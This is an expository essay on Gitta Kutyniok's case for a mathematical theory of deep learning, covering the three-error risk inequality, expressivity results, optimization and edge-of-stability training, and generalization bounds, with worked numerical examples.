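# Gitta Kutyniok's case for a mathematical theory of deep learning

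## The argument and the seven open problems

Deep learning is the part of artificial intelligence that trains deep neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters, on examples. It underlies today's image recognition, speech recognition and chatbots. Mathematicians can explain only some of its success. The German mathematician Gitta Kutyniok argues that this gap matters in practice, because nobody can make neural networks reliable without a rigorous theory.

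Kutyniok came to deep learning from harmonic analysis, the study of how to break signals down into simple building blocks. She helped develop shearlets, a system of elongated, oriented building blocks suited to the edges in images. Since 2020 she has worked at LMU Munich, where she holds the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence.

Kutyniok set out the case in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey for the International Congress of Mathematicians. The survey accompanies her invited sectional lecture of 12 July 2022 in Section 15, Numerical Analysis and Scientific Computing (International Congress of Mathematicians, *Sectional Schedule By Day*, 2022; International Mathematical Union, *Program Committee 2022*).

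### Networks, training and risk

A neural network consists of artificial neurons, each of which is a small function. A neuron multiplies every input by a number (a weight), sums the results, adds another number (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. The most common one is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a ReLU neuron with weights 3 and −4 and bias −1, the inputs 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. The inputs 2 and 2 give 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, so the output is 0.

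Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In symbols, a network with L layers is the function

Φ(x) = T_L ρ(T_{L−1} ρ(… ρ(T_1 x))),

where ρ is the activation function and each T is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. The parameters add up quickly. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, a longer survey that Kutyniok co-wrote, draw a toy network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and six neurons, and one output. It already has 53 weights and biases.

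To train a network, one starts with examples, each of them an input x with its correct output y, and sets some aside for testing. One then fixes the architecture (how many layers, how many neurons in each, which activation function) and adjusts the weights and biases to fit the remaining m examples. The quantity to push down is the empirical risk, the average squared error on the training examples:

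R̂(Φ) = (1/m) × the sum of (Φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all m examples.

The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it picks a few examples at random, computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on them, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

A network with low empirical risk may have memorized its examples and be useless on anything else. The goal is a low risk R(Φ), the average squared error over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute R(Φ) directly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every input. Kutyniok's definition counts every input equally, while Berner and colleagues weight inputs by how often they occur. Their weighting suits photographs better, since nearly all possible combinations of pixel values look like static.

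### Three errors in one inequality

The theory Kutyniok describes hangs on an inequality that bounds the risk of a trained network. Call the trained network Φ⁰, and let Φ* be the network with the lowest risk among all networks of the same architecture. Nobody knows Φ*, but one can still add and subtract its errors:

R(Φ⁰) = [R(Φ⁰) − R̂(Φ⁰)] + [R̂(Φ⁰) − R̂(Φ*)] + [R̂(Φ*) − R(Φ*)] + R(Φ*).

Everything on the right cancels except R(Φ⁰), so this is bookkeeping so far. The first and third brackets each compare risk with empirical risk for a single network. Neither can exceed the largest such gap for any network in the class, and since there are two of them, that gap enters twice. The second bracket compares Φ⁰ with Φ* on the training examples. Swapping Φ* for whichever network fits those examples best can only make the bracket larger. The final term is the lowest risk the architecture permits.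 Put together:

risk of the trained network ≤ optimization error + 2 × generalization error + approximation error.

Suppose training stops 0.02 above the lowest empirical risk the architecture allows, risk and empirical risk differ by at most 0.03 for every network in the class, and the best of these networks has a risk of 0.01. The trained network's risk is then at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.09. Risk here is an average of squared errors, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.3.

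Kutyniok derives a research thread from each term. Expressivity concerns the approximation error, or how well the best network of a given architecture could do, and draws on approximation theory and harmonic analysis, Kutyniok's own fields. Optimization concerns why stochastic gradient descent gets close to the lowest empirical risk. Generalization concerns the gap between performance on training examples and on new data, and relies on probability and statistics. Reducing one term can increase another, because a larger class of networks contains better approximations but is also more likely to include a network that does well on the training examples and badly elsewhere.

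Explainability is a fourth thread, and no term of the inequality corresponds to it. The aim is to determine which features of an input led to a particular output, given a finished network whose training history may be unknown. That could remain unclear even if the network's risk were near zero. Berner and colleagues likewise place the study of learned features outside the classical theory, which covers only the three errors.

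### From unreliable networks to the need for theory

Kutyniok's survey begins its case with how people build networks, which she describes as a slow search for a suitable architecture followed by a delicate training process that relies on trial and error. This process gives no bound on the error of the result. Sometimes a small change to the input also produces a drastically different output, as when a few stickers on a traffic sign lead an autonomous vehicle to a wrong decision. Kutyniok attributes these problems to the lack of mathematical foundations and holds that only a profound mathematical approach can deal with the robustness problem.

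Kutyniok (2025), in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, an essay in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, widened the list of symptoms to accidents with robots, break-ins to hospital AI systems, violations of privacy, and biased or opaque decisions. A similar list opens an article for SIAM News, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, in which Kutyniok, in *The Mathematics of Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, calls unreliability a current problem and a source of danger. In the essay the conclusion is categorical. Reliable AI, Kutyniok writes, "can only be achieved by a deep understanding", meaning a theory of the algorithms, and such a theory would allow error bounds of the kind that engineers in other fields take for granted. (The essay also brings in legal demands for explanations and the limits of digital hardware.)

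This claim is stronger than the one Kutyniok had made a few years before in a paper with Berner and colleagues. There, they give simple curiosity as the primary scientific reason to study deep learning mathematically. They add that theory often leads to better methods and "may also be necessary" where an application demands control and predictability, as in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

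The premise that error bounds are missing needs qualifying, because one kind of bound is easy to get. Suppose a trained network misclassifies 5% of 10,000 test images not used in its training. A standard inequality, which Berner and colleagues state in a more general form, then puts the true error rate within about 1.6 percentage points of 5%, with 99% confidence. This requires no theory of deep learning, only that the test images are independent draws from the same source as the images the network will classify later. Such a test cannot give a bound before the network is trained, a bound that still holds if the data change, or a guarantee about the worst case, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. The three-error inequality doesn't cover worst cases either, since it also bounds an average, so Kutyniok lists robustness as a further topic to study.

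Theory also cannot provide useful error bounds without assuming something about the data, and somebody has to check empirically that the scans in a given hospital satisfy the assumption. Berner and colleagues cite a "no free lunch" theorem: for every learning algorithm, there is some source of data on which its expected error approaches the best achievable value arbitrarily slowly as the number of examples grows. Some of the symptoms in the essay also seem to have little to do with the proposed theory. A break-in to a hospital's computers, for example, may have nothing to do with approximation or generalization error.

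### The alchemy dispute

To support her case, Kutyniok cites Ali Rahimi of Google, who said in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become a form of alchemy. He was giving a speech to accept an award for an older paper written with Benjamin Recht. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day (Synced, 2017).

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as telescopes came before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He also saw a danger in demanding guarantees too early. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks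 worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge.

Kutyniok's diagnosis comes partly from Rahimi and Recht, but her remedy is her own. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, located the problem in pedagogy rather than theory, and wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". In the lecture slides *Reliable AI*, Kutyniok (2024) still asked whether artificial intelligence equals alchemy.

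AI systems have become vastly more capable since 2017 without a complete theory coming first. This clearly favors LeCun on one point and weakens Kutyniok's argument about trial and error. The American Mathematical Society makes a similar complaint in a white paper, arguing that deeper mathematical understanding would let developers make the most effective choice first instead of eventually by chance. That may be true, but trial and error has evidently worked, even if slowly.

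It is less clear that progress in capability counts against a claim about guarantees, because a system can succeed nearly every time while nobody can say when it will fail. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a Windows on Theory blog post on the dispute, likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. A cipher may protect messages for years and then fail when an attacker finds the trick, so its daily record is poor evidence about the worst case. A network that faces deliberately altered inputs is in much the same position. LeCun's history concerns what people can build rather than what they can guarantee about it, so it does not settle the matter.

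The word "only" is the weaker part of the claim about guarantees. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, call for mathematical verification as a national mission. Verification, in the usual sense, means proving that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof holds no matter who or what wrote the program, so it can guarantee AI-written code without any theory of the network that wrote it. But someone must be able to write down what a correct result is, which is often possible for code. Nobody knows how to do that for recognizing a stop sign in a photograph, and Kutyniok's claim looks much more plausible there.

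Other mathematicians still make the general case, though some do so less categorically. In the TIME essay *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Fields medalist Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics "critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a problem or technology".

### Seven questions

Kutyniok ends the survey with seven open problems and credits them to Berner and colleagues, who had collected them as questions that classical learning theory could not answer. In plain words, and with the thread to which each belongs, they are:

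| | Question | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do many layers add, when a single hidden layer can in principle approximate any continuous function? | Expressivity |
| 2 | Which aspects of an architecture affect how well a network performs? | Mainly expressivity |
| 3 | Why does stochastic gradient descent find good parameters, when it could easily get stuck at bad ones? | Optimization |
| 4 | Why do very large networks not simply memorize their examples and fail on new data? | Generalization |
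| 5 | Why do networks cope with inputs of very many variables, where the cost of classical methods explodes? | Expressivity |
| 6 | Which features of the data do deep networks learn? | Explainability |
| 7 | Can networks replace highly specialized numerical algorithms in the natural sciences? | AI for mathematical problems |

Kutyniok names the threads that the list covers but does not assign each question to a thread. The second question fits least neatly, because a design choice can change what a network can represent, how easily it trains, or both.

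None of the seven problems comes with a criterion for a solution. Three are "why" questions, which can be given partial answers almost indefinitely. For example, a theorem about networks with one hidden layer explains something but leaves the rest open. Berner and colleagues do come close to naming a goal for architectures, which is to prove theorems that identify which designs will work for a specific problem and which will do worse. By contrast, Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that AI systems had proved several exactly stated conjectures that year, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which is precise enough for a computer to check the proof.

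The argument holds that reliability requires theory, but the list of problems is too vague to settle which theorem would be enough. A full answer to the fourth question would explain why large networks tend to do well on new data, but it might still not give a hospital a usable error bound for the particular network it has bought.

### AI for mathematical problems

The seventh question belongs to the survey's second direction, which uses neural networks to solve mathematical problems. Kutyniok's main example is computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs the inside of an object from X-ray measurements along many lines through it. In limited-angle CT, measurements are missing for a whole block of directions, 40° of the 180° in the survey's example, and many different images may fit the remaining measurements about equally well. A classical solver picks one by minimizing the sum of two terms,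 one measuring how far the image departs from the measurements and the other penalizing implausible images, such as those that need many shearlets to describe them. The hybrid method adds to this framework a neural network trained to detect edges and their directions, and uses the detected edges and directions in the penalty term. Kutyniok told Research in Bavaria that combining physical models with AI like this means "uniting the best of both worlds". According to Kutyniok, the reconstructions are significantly better than those from the classical method with shearlets. The survey supports this with sample images but gives no bound on the error, so one of Kutyniok's best examples lacks the kind of guarantee the argument calls for.

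## Expressivity: what a network can represent, and at what size

Expressivity is the one area where mathematicians do have error bounds for neural networks, and Kutyniok considers it perhaps the richest in results. These bounds limit the approximation error, whether or not anyone can find the network that achieves it. Kutyniok measures a network's size by its complexity, C, which is the number of nonzero weights and biases. A single neuron with weights 3 and −4 and bias −1 has a complexity of 3. C is a rough guide to how much memory the network needs.

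### Universal approximation and the role of depth

The best-known result is the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, a network with one hidden layer can match the function to within that tolerance everywhere in the region, provided the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial.

In the book chapter *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, Li and Kutyniok (2025) give a short argument that networks with smooth activation functions can approximate any continuous function. Subtracting the outputs of two neurons whose weights differ by a tiny amount, then dividing by that amount, gives almost a derivative. For weights near zero, this is almost proportional to the input x. Combinations of more neurons give x², x³ and so on in the same way. Sums of these powers are polynomials, which can come as close as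 one likes to any continuous function.

As Kutyniok points out, the theorem gives no bound on the size of the network and does not explain why depth is so important. If anything, it makes depth look unnecessary. Li and Kutyniok also prove a version for deep, narrow ReLU networks, with the error measured by its integral. So either width or depth is enough in principle, but they differ in how large a network they require.

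Their chapter shows the difference with a sawtooth. Let h be the function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 on [0, 1/2] and falls linearly back to 0 on [1/2, 1]. Three ReLU neurons can compute it. Applying h to its own output gives two teeth, and each further application doubles the number. Applying h 20 times gives a graph with about a million straight pieces and takes about 60 neurons. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer and one input gains at most one piece per neuron, so it would need about a million neurons.

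Sawtooths are useful because they add up to a parabola. Write h₁ for h, h₂ for h applied twice, and so on. Then, for x between 0 and 1,

x² = x − h₁(x)/4 − h₂(x)/16 − h₃(x)/64 − …

At x = 1/4, for example, h₁ is 1/2, h₂ is 1 and all later terms are 0, which gives 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. Ten terms bring the error below one in a million everywhere on the interval, with about 50 neurons. With one hidden layer, the same accuracy takes about 350 neurons, and the ratio grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. Squares also give products, since xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²], and products give polynomials in many variables.

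This is a partial answer to Kutyniok's first question, about what many layers add. For some functions, including simple smooth ones, adding depth achieves a given accuracy with a far smaller network than adding width does. This doesn't mean that every task needs a deep network.

### The curse of dimensionality

For functions with s continuous derivatives in d variables, Kutyniok quotes a rate. There is a sequence of ReLU networks, the nth of which has about log n layers, whose largest error shrinks like

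error ≈ C^(−s/d).

Approximating a function of d variables to within an error of ε takes about ε^(−d/s) weights and biases, ignoring constants. With s = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 10^d, so two variables need about 100 parameters and 20 variables need about 10²⁰. This exponential growth with d is called the curse of dimensionality. Even a grayscale image of only 28 × 28 pixels has 784 variables.

Smoothness reduces the number of parameters needed. By the same formula, a function of 20 variables with 20 derivatives would again need only about 100 parameters, though the ignored constants may be large. But there is no reason to think that the function that distinguishes cats from dogs is that smooth. If networks can approximate functions of hundreds of variables, those functions must have some other helpful structure. Li and Kutyniok consider Korobov functions, whose mixed derivatives, taken in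 several variables at once, are bounded. Kutyniok's earlier work concerns a different kind of structure, the edges in images.

### A minimum size, and networks that reach it

*Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues, 2017), which Kutyniok co-wrote, first establishes how small a network can be. Suppose some method produces, for every image in a certain class, a network that reproduces the image with error at most ε. The network is then a compressed file of the image, because anyone can recompute the image from the weights. If each weight takes about log(1/ε) bits, a network with M connections takes at most about M × log M × log(1/ε) bits. Information theory sets a minimum file length for the class, whatever the method of compression. M therefore also has a minimum, which no training method can get below.

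The condition on the bits matters, although Kutyniok's survey omits it along with other technicalities. Bölcskei and colleagues cite a peculiar activation function that lets a network of fixed size approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. For two input variables, 117 connections are enough. But the weights become enormous as the tolerance shrinks, so a few weights store information that would otherwise require many.

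Their main example is the class of cartoon-like functions, a simplified model of images. Such an image consists of two smooth regions, and the boundary between them is a smooth curve. For the standard version, with two derivatives, the minimum is about 1/ε connections. In other words, the error of a network with N connections cannot shrink faster than about 1/N. (The error here is the root-mean-square error over the image.)

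Shearlets reach this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and wavelets do not. A rough calculation shows why. At a fine scale, a wavelet is a small square patch of side w. A shearlet is a strip of width w and length √w, turned to follow the edge. A smooth curve deviates from a straight line by only about w over a length of √w, so the strip still fits, and an edge of length 1 takes about 1/w wavelets but only 1/√w shearlets. In both cases, the remaining error is confined to a band of area about w, so the root-mean-square error is about √w. With N building blocks, the error is about 1/√N for wavelets and 1/N for shearlets. An error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 wavelets or 100 shearlets.

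A network needs only a fixed number of weights for each shearlet, because all shearlets are stretched, sheared and shifted versions of a few functions, and a network can stretch, shear and shift its input in its first layer. Bölcskei and colleagues take the N shearlets that best approximate the image, run the N small networks side by side and add up their outputs. The total size is proportional to N, and the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/N. The proof covers smoothed versions of the ReLU and certain sigmoid-type activation functions. With a smoothed ReLU, two hidden layers are enough, so this result doesn't support the idea that images require great depth.

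The same construction works for any affine system, which is built from stretched, sheared and shifted copies of a suitable function. Kutyniok concludes that deep networks achieve the "optimal approximation properties of all affine systems combined". Whenever some affine system has the best possible rate for a class of functions, networks have that rate too, and nobody needs to know in advance which system it is. The minimum size still prevents networks from beating shearlets on cartoon-like images. The result doesn't cover functions for which every affine system does badly. It also concerns only how fast the error shrinks, so a network may still be many times larger than the shearlet formula it copies.

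Researchers have also used proof by imitation for newer architectures. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020), an earlier review with the same title as the 2025 chapter, covers convolutional, residual and recurrent networks. Li and Kutyniok explain that attention, the central operation in the transformers behind today's chatbots, can approximate a convolution, the operation that image networks use, and that this is the main idea behind universality results for transformers. Those results show that transformers can represent a great deal, but they don't explain why transformers often work better than earlier architectures, which is the subject of Kutyniok's second question, on architectures.

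### Parametric differential equations

Engineers often have to solve the same differential equation many times with different settings. For example, a metal plate may consist of p pieces, each with an adjustable conductivity, and an engineer may want the temperature at D points of a fine grid for every choice of conductivities. The computation needed to cover all choices could grow exponentially with p.

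The reduced basis method is a classical shortcut. One solves the equation for several settings and uses these solutions to build a small set of r basis functions, whose combinations come close to every other solution. Each new setting then requires solving only r linear equations.

Kutyniok, Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks and Parametric PDEs*, prove that a ReLU network can do the same job with a size of about

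r³ × (a power of log(1/ε)) + r × D.

The proof starts from the parabola above. A network that can approximate squares can also multiply numbers, and multiplying two r × r matrices takes r³ such multiplications. Repeated matrix multiplication gives the sum 1 + A + A² + …, which approaches the inverse of 1 − A if A is small enough, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. A network that can invert a matrix can solve the small linear system, and one last layer converts the answer back to the fine grid. For r = 20 and D = 10,000, the two terms are 8,000 and 200,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of settings p affects only the size of the part of the network that sets up the small system, and the theorem assumes that this part is small.

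The theorem covers linear, symmetric problems that satisfy a stability condition called coercivity. It does not cover training, so Geist, Petersen and colleagues, including Kutyniok, tested trained networks in *Numerical Solution of the Parametric Diffusion Equation by Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They used the diffusion equation on a square and kept the same fully connected architecture, so that only the problem changed. The test cases differed in the number of settings and in how the settings shaped the material, for example smoothly or through overlapping or separate patches. The team trained on randomly chosen examples, repeated the runs with different numbers of them, and checked afterwards that training converged about equally well in all cases.

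Depending on the test case, the error stayed about constant as p grew, increased like log p, or increased like a power of p. If p goes from 10 to 100, logarithmic growth doubles the error, growth in proportion to p multiplies it by ten, and growth like 2^p multiplies it by about 10²⁷. Geist and colleagues did not see exponential growth in any test case, and the cases they had designed to be more complex did have larger errors. This is good evidence that the theory matters in practice, at least for this equation. However, p was limited because the grid had to fit on a workstation and still resolve the settings, so the results don't establish how the error grows at larger p.

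These results give a reasonable answer to Kutyniok's fifth question, about high dimensions, in one setting. Networks can handle many variables when the solutions have few degrees of freedom. Whether photographs or text have such structure, and of what kind, is a separate question. The results are less encouraging on the seventh question, about replacing specialized algorithms. Kutyniok and colleagues conclude only that properly trained networks are as efficient as the reduced basis method in terms of free parameters, and their network achieves this by copying that method. Networks are more flexible in practice, since Geist and colleagues could use the same setup for any such equation and needed only examples of its solutions.

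### The theory-to-practice gap

All of these theorems state that a good network exists, but training may be unable to find it from a limited number of examples. When Bölcskei and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on an image with a curved edge, the error "did not come close" to shrinking like 1/M, where M is the number of connections. They got that rate only after training a large network with about 10,000 connections and then using the Lasso, a statistical method, to pick out the most useful parts. Encouragingly, many of those parts looked like shearlets.

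Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, show that better training methods alone cannot remove the difficulty. They consider all functions of d variables that networks can approximate at a given rate, for instance with error 1/n using n weights. Their result covers any algorithm that works from the function's values at a finite number of points, including stochastic gradient descent. To guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere, such an algorithm needs at least about ε^(−d) points, however well networks can approximate the function. With 20 variables and ε = 0.01, a network with 100 weights may be accurate enough, but an algorithm could need 10⁴⁰ samples to guarantee finding one.

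The reason is that a small ReLU network can produce a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. If the spike falls between the sample points, the samples match those of the zero function, so no algorithm can use them to tell the two functions apart. In 20 dimensions there is a lot of room between sample points. Polynomials can't produce such a function, and Grohs and Voigtlaender note that samples suffice to achieve the full theoretical rate for classical smooth functions.

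The gap is much smaller for the root-mean-square error, because a narrow spike hardly affects an average. If networks approximate the function fast enough, some algorithm achieves an error of nearly 1/√m from m samples, though it might take impossibly long to run. Again ignoring constants, about 10,000 samples would then be enough for an error of 0.01 in any dimension. The result is therefore a more serious obstacle to worst-case guarantees, such as one for altered stop signs, than to Kutyniok's risk inequality, which bounds an average.

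Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that their result holds only if all one knows about the function is that networks approximate it well. Someone who knows more can rule out the spikes. In the diffusion problem, for example, the solutions lie close to a small set of basis functions, and the networks that Geist and colleagues trained did not suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Avoiding the gap therefore requires finding the right additional assumptions and checking that they hold in a given application.

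Kutyniok's group has recently looked for such assumptions. In *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) study functionals, which turn a function into a single number. For example, a functional might give the total heat loss for a temperature map. They assume that a few elements of a known dictionary can describe each input function well. A convolutional network finds those elements from the function's values at finitely many points, and a fully connected network computes the number from them. Random points suffice, which helps because real measurements rarely lie on an ideal grid.

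For one family of smooth inputs, the error shrinks like a power of 1/log K, where K is the number of nonzero parameters, multiplied by a power of log log K. The dimension affects only the log log K factor. This is a great improvement over exponential growth, but the error still falls very slowly. If it falls like 1/log K, halving it requires squaring the number of parameters, for example from a million to a trillion. The log log K factor can also be large. For a trillion parameters, log log K is only about 3.3, but if the power were 20, the factor would exceed 10¹⁰.

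The random points also leave part of the theory-to-practice gap open. Each input function is measured at these points, but training requires many input functions together with the correct answers. Li and colleagues prove that a suitable network exists given these measurements, but leave open how many training examples are needed to find it.

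## Optimization and generalization: what training finds and whether it holds on new data

Even if a good network exists, training has to find it, and the network then has to work on inputs outside the training set. In 2022 Kutyniok judged that the theory of both steps was far behind the theory of expressivity. Most results on optimization concerned shallow networks, and generalization was perhaps the least explored and most difficult area.

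### Why training could fail

Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Using millions of examples at every step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent uses a noisy estimate of this direction.

Training is guaranteed to converge if the loss (the training error as a function of the parameters) is convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two points is never higher than the average of the losses at those points. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum.

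Neural networks don't have this property. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and its only training example is x = 1 with the correct output 1, so the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Large networks have a huge number of equivalent solutions, since swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. There may be many points between these solutions where gradient descent can get stuck.

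### Proofs for very wide networks

Some convergence proofs for deep networks existed by 2022. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Allen-Zhu and others for deep ReLU networks. The proof requires well-separated training inputs and very wide layers.

Proofs of this kind typically rely on the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies the derivatives of the network's two outputs with respect to each parameter, and adds up the products. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. If Θ is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and r is the list of current errors on them, a small step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors gives

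new r ≈ (1 − ηΘ) r.

If Θ stays fixed, each part of the error shrinks at a constant rate, and the smallest eigenvalue of Θ determines the slowest rate. With η = 0.1 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.5, the slowest part shrinks by 5% per step and falls below 1% of its initial size within 100 steps. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the parameters of a sufficiently wide network move so little during training that Θ stays close to its initial value. The non-convex problem then behaves almost like a convex one.

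*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) puts the width required by one theorem about two-layer networks at an impractical 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons, even on small examples. A fixed kernel also rules out feature learning, in which the network's inner layers gradually change what they respond to. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes feature learning as characteristic of practical deep networks.

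Kutyniok's group has measured how far more ordinary networks depart from this theory. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 small images. The networks had 2 to 32 layers and a width of 16 to 256 channels per layer. The kernel generally rotated more during training when the network was deeper relative to its width. In one setup with 256 channels, adding layers increased the rotation about tenfold. In relatively shallow and wide networks, the kernel roughly kept its direction, but the change in its size was about as large as the kernel itself.

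Test accuracy stayed near 90% in almost all of these networks, so leaving the kernel regime did not noticeably reduce it. The experiments cover only one family of networks and one easy task, but they suggest that a theory with a fixed kernel poorly describes how even modest networks train.

### The edge of stability

Theories of training often assume a tiny learning rate, but people use larger ones, and the size affects which solution training finds. For the loss ½aw², where a is the curvature, the slope is aw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, and w goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and w diverges, going from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25. A learning rate of 0.1 is stable only where the curvature is below 2/0.1 = 20.

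The loss of a network curves differently in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. In 2021 Cohen and others found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss still falls over time, though not at every step. Gradient descent cannot settle at a solution with sharpness above 2/η, so larger learning rates favor flatter solutions. Tiny learning rates, at least in simple models, favor solutions with a small norm, meaning small weights overall. Researchers have used each of these biases to explain why networks do well on new data.

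*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), by Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, including Kutyniok, shows that the two biases work against each other. Their basic network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons and trains on 5,000 images, either handwritten digits or small color photographs. For each setup, they tried at least 20 learning rates, starting every run from the same initial weights and stopping it at the same training loss.

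Below a critical learning rate, the norm and sharpness of the solution hardly changed. Above it, sharpness fell roughly as 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the norm generally grew. The critical rate is about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training would reach with infinitely small steps. If that sharpness is 100, for example, the critical rate is about 0.02, and a rate of 0.04 gives a solution with a sharpness of about 50.

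The smallest norm never gave the best results on new data. In 24 of 48 configurations, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate, although Matveev and colleagues marked six of these as inconclusive. Among the other 24, the highest learning rates did best in the clear cases. Many configurations share the same images and initial weights, so they are not independent.

A model with two weights shows how an intermediate rate can win. It predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, while the true rule is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The only training example has x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 3 and y = 1. Infinitely many choices of weights fit it exactly, including these three:

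| Exact fit | w₁² | w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 | 1.22 |
| Best on new data | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.84 |
| Lowest sharpness | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |

Risk is half the average squared error, and noise accounts for 0.5 of it. A learning rate of 0.1 allows a sharpness of up to 20, so gradient descent from small initial weights ends near the solution with the smallest norm. At a rate of 0.26, the limit is 7.7, which rules out that solution but still permits the best one. Much larger rates would push training towards the flattest solution, the worst of the three, but training diverges before reaching it.

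This is a useful counterexample to any explanation based on a single bias. It does not explain why training reaches a low error, which is Kutyniok's third question and remains largely open for realistic networks. The main experiments also use ordinary gradient descent on all examples at once, although a few runs with stochastic gradient descent show a similar trade-off.

### Why the classical bounds fail

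The classical way to bound the generalization error uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If V is the VC dimension and m the number of training examples, the bound that Kutyniok quotes is

generalization error ≤ √((V + log(1/δ))/m), with probability 1 − δ.

For V = 1,000 and a million examples, this is about 0.03. For V = 10⁸, a plausible value for a large network, it is √100 = 10. The share of misclassified images can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 10 billion examples.

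Real networks behave much better than this, as a pattern called double descent shows. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. (The survey's text reverses the rise and the second fall.) A plausible explanation is that a network of that size has almost no alternative ways to fit the data, so the function it computes has to bend sharply to match every noisy example. A larger network can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training may find one that bends less sharply.

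The classical bound doesn't account for this because it covers every network in the class, including ones that training would never find. If an architecture can fit any labeling of 100 million points, some network with that architecture gets a million training examples right and the other 99 million points wrong, so the largest gap between risk and empirical risk is close to 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that even counting only the networks that training actually produces may not fix this. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues write that training seems to find solutions that are good on a large scale but have microscopic fluctuations, which are enough to spoil a uniform bound.

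This is a serious problem for the inequality at the center of Kutyniok's survey, because its generalization term is such a worst case over the whole class. The inequality is still true, but it may never give a useful number for a large network. Returning to the step before the worst case was introduced partly fixes this. That step contains two gaps. The first is for the best network in the class, which doesn't depend on the training examples, so ordinary statistics can bound it. The second is for the trained network and depends on the training process that produced it. Generalization then can't be treated separately from optimization, as the effect of the learning rate on test error also suggests.

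### The price of a smooth fit

Overparameterization may be necessary to fit data smoothly. Fitting n examples exactly takes only about n parameters, but Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) implies that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input variables. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 47 million parameters, up to constants.

The proof is a counting argument. Let L be the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in the input. When the input's dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, provided the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, as points spread evenly over a sphere do. The probability that such a function matches the noise in n labels is therefore tiny, roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce about e^p distinguishable functions, so a match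 is likely only if p is at least about nd/L². With 60,000 parameters, L would have to be about √784 = 28. Images may require far fewer parameters, since d can stand for the number of ways in which they actually vary. If d is 20, then 1.2 million parameters would be enough to satisfy the law.

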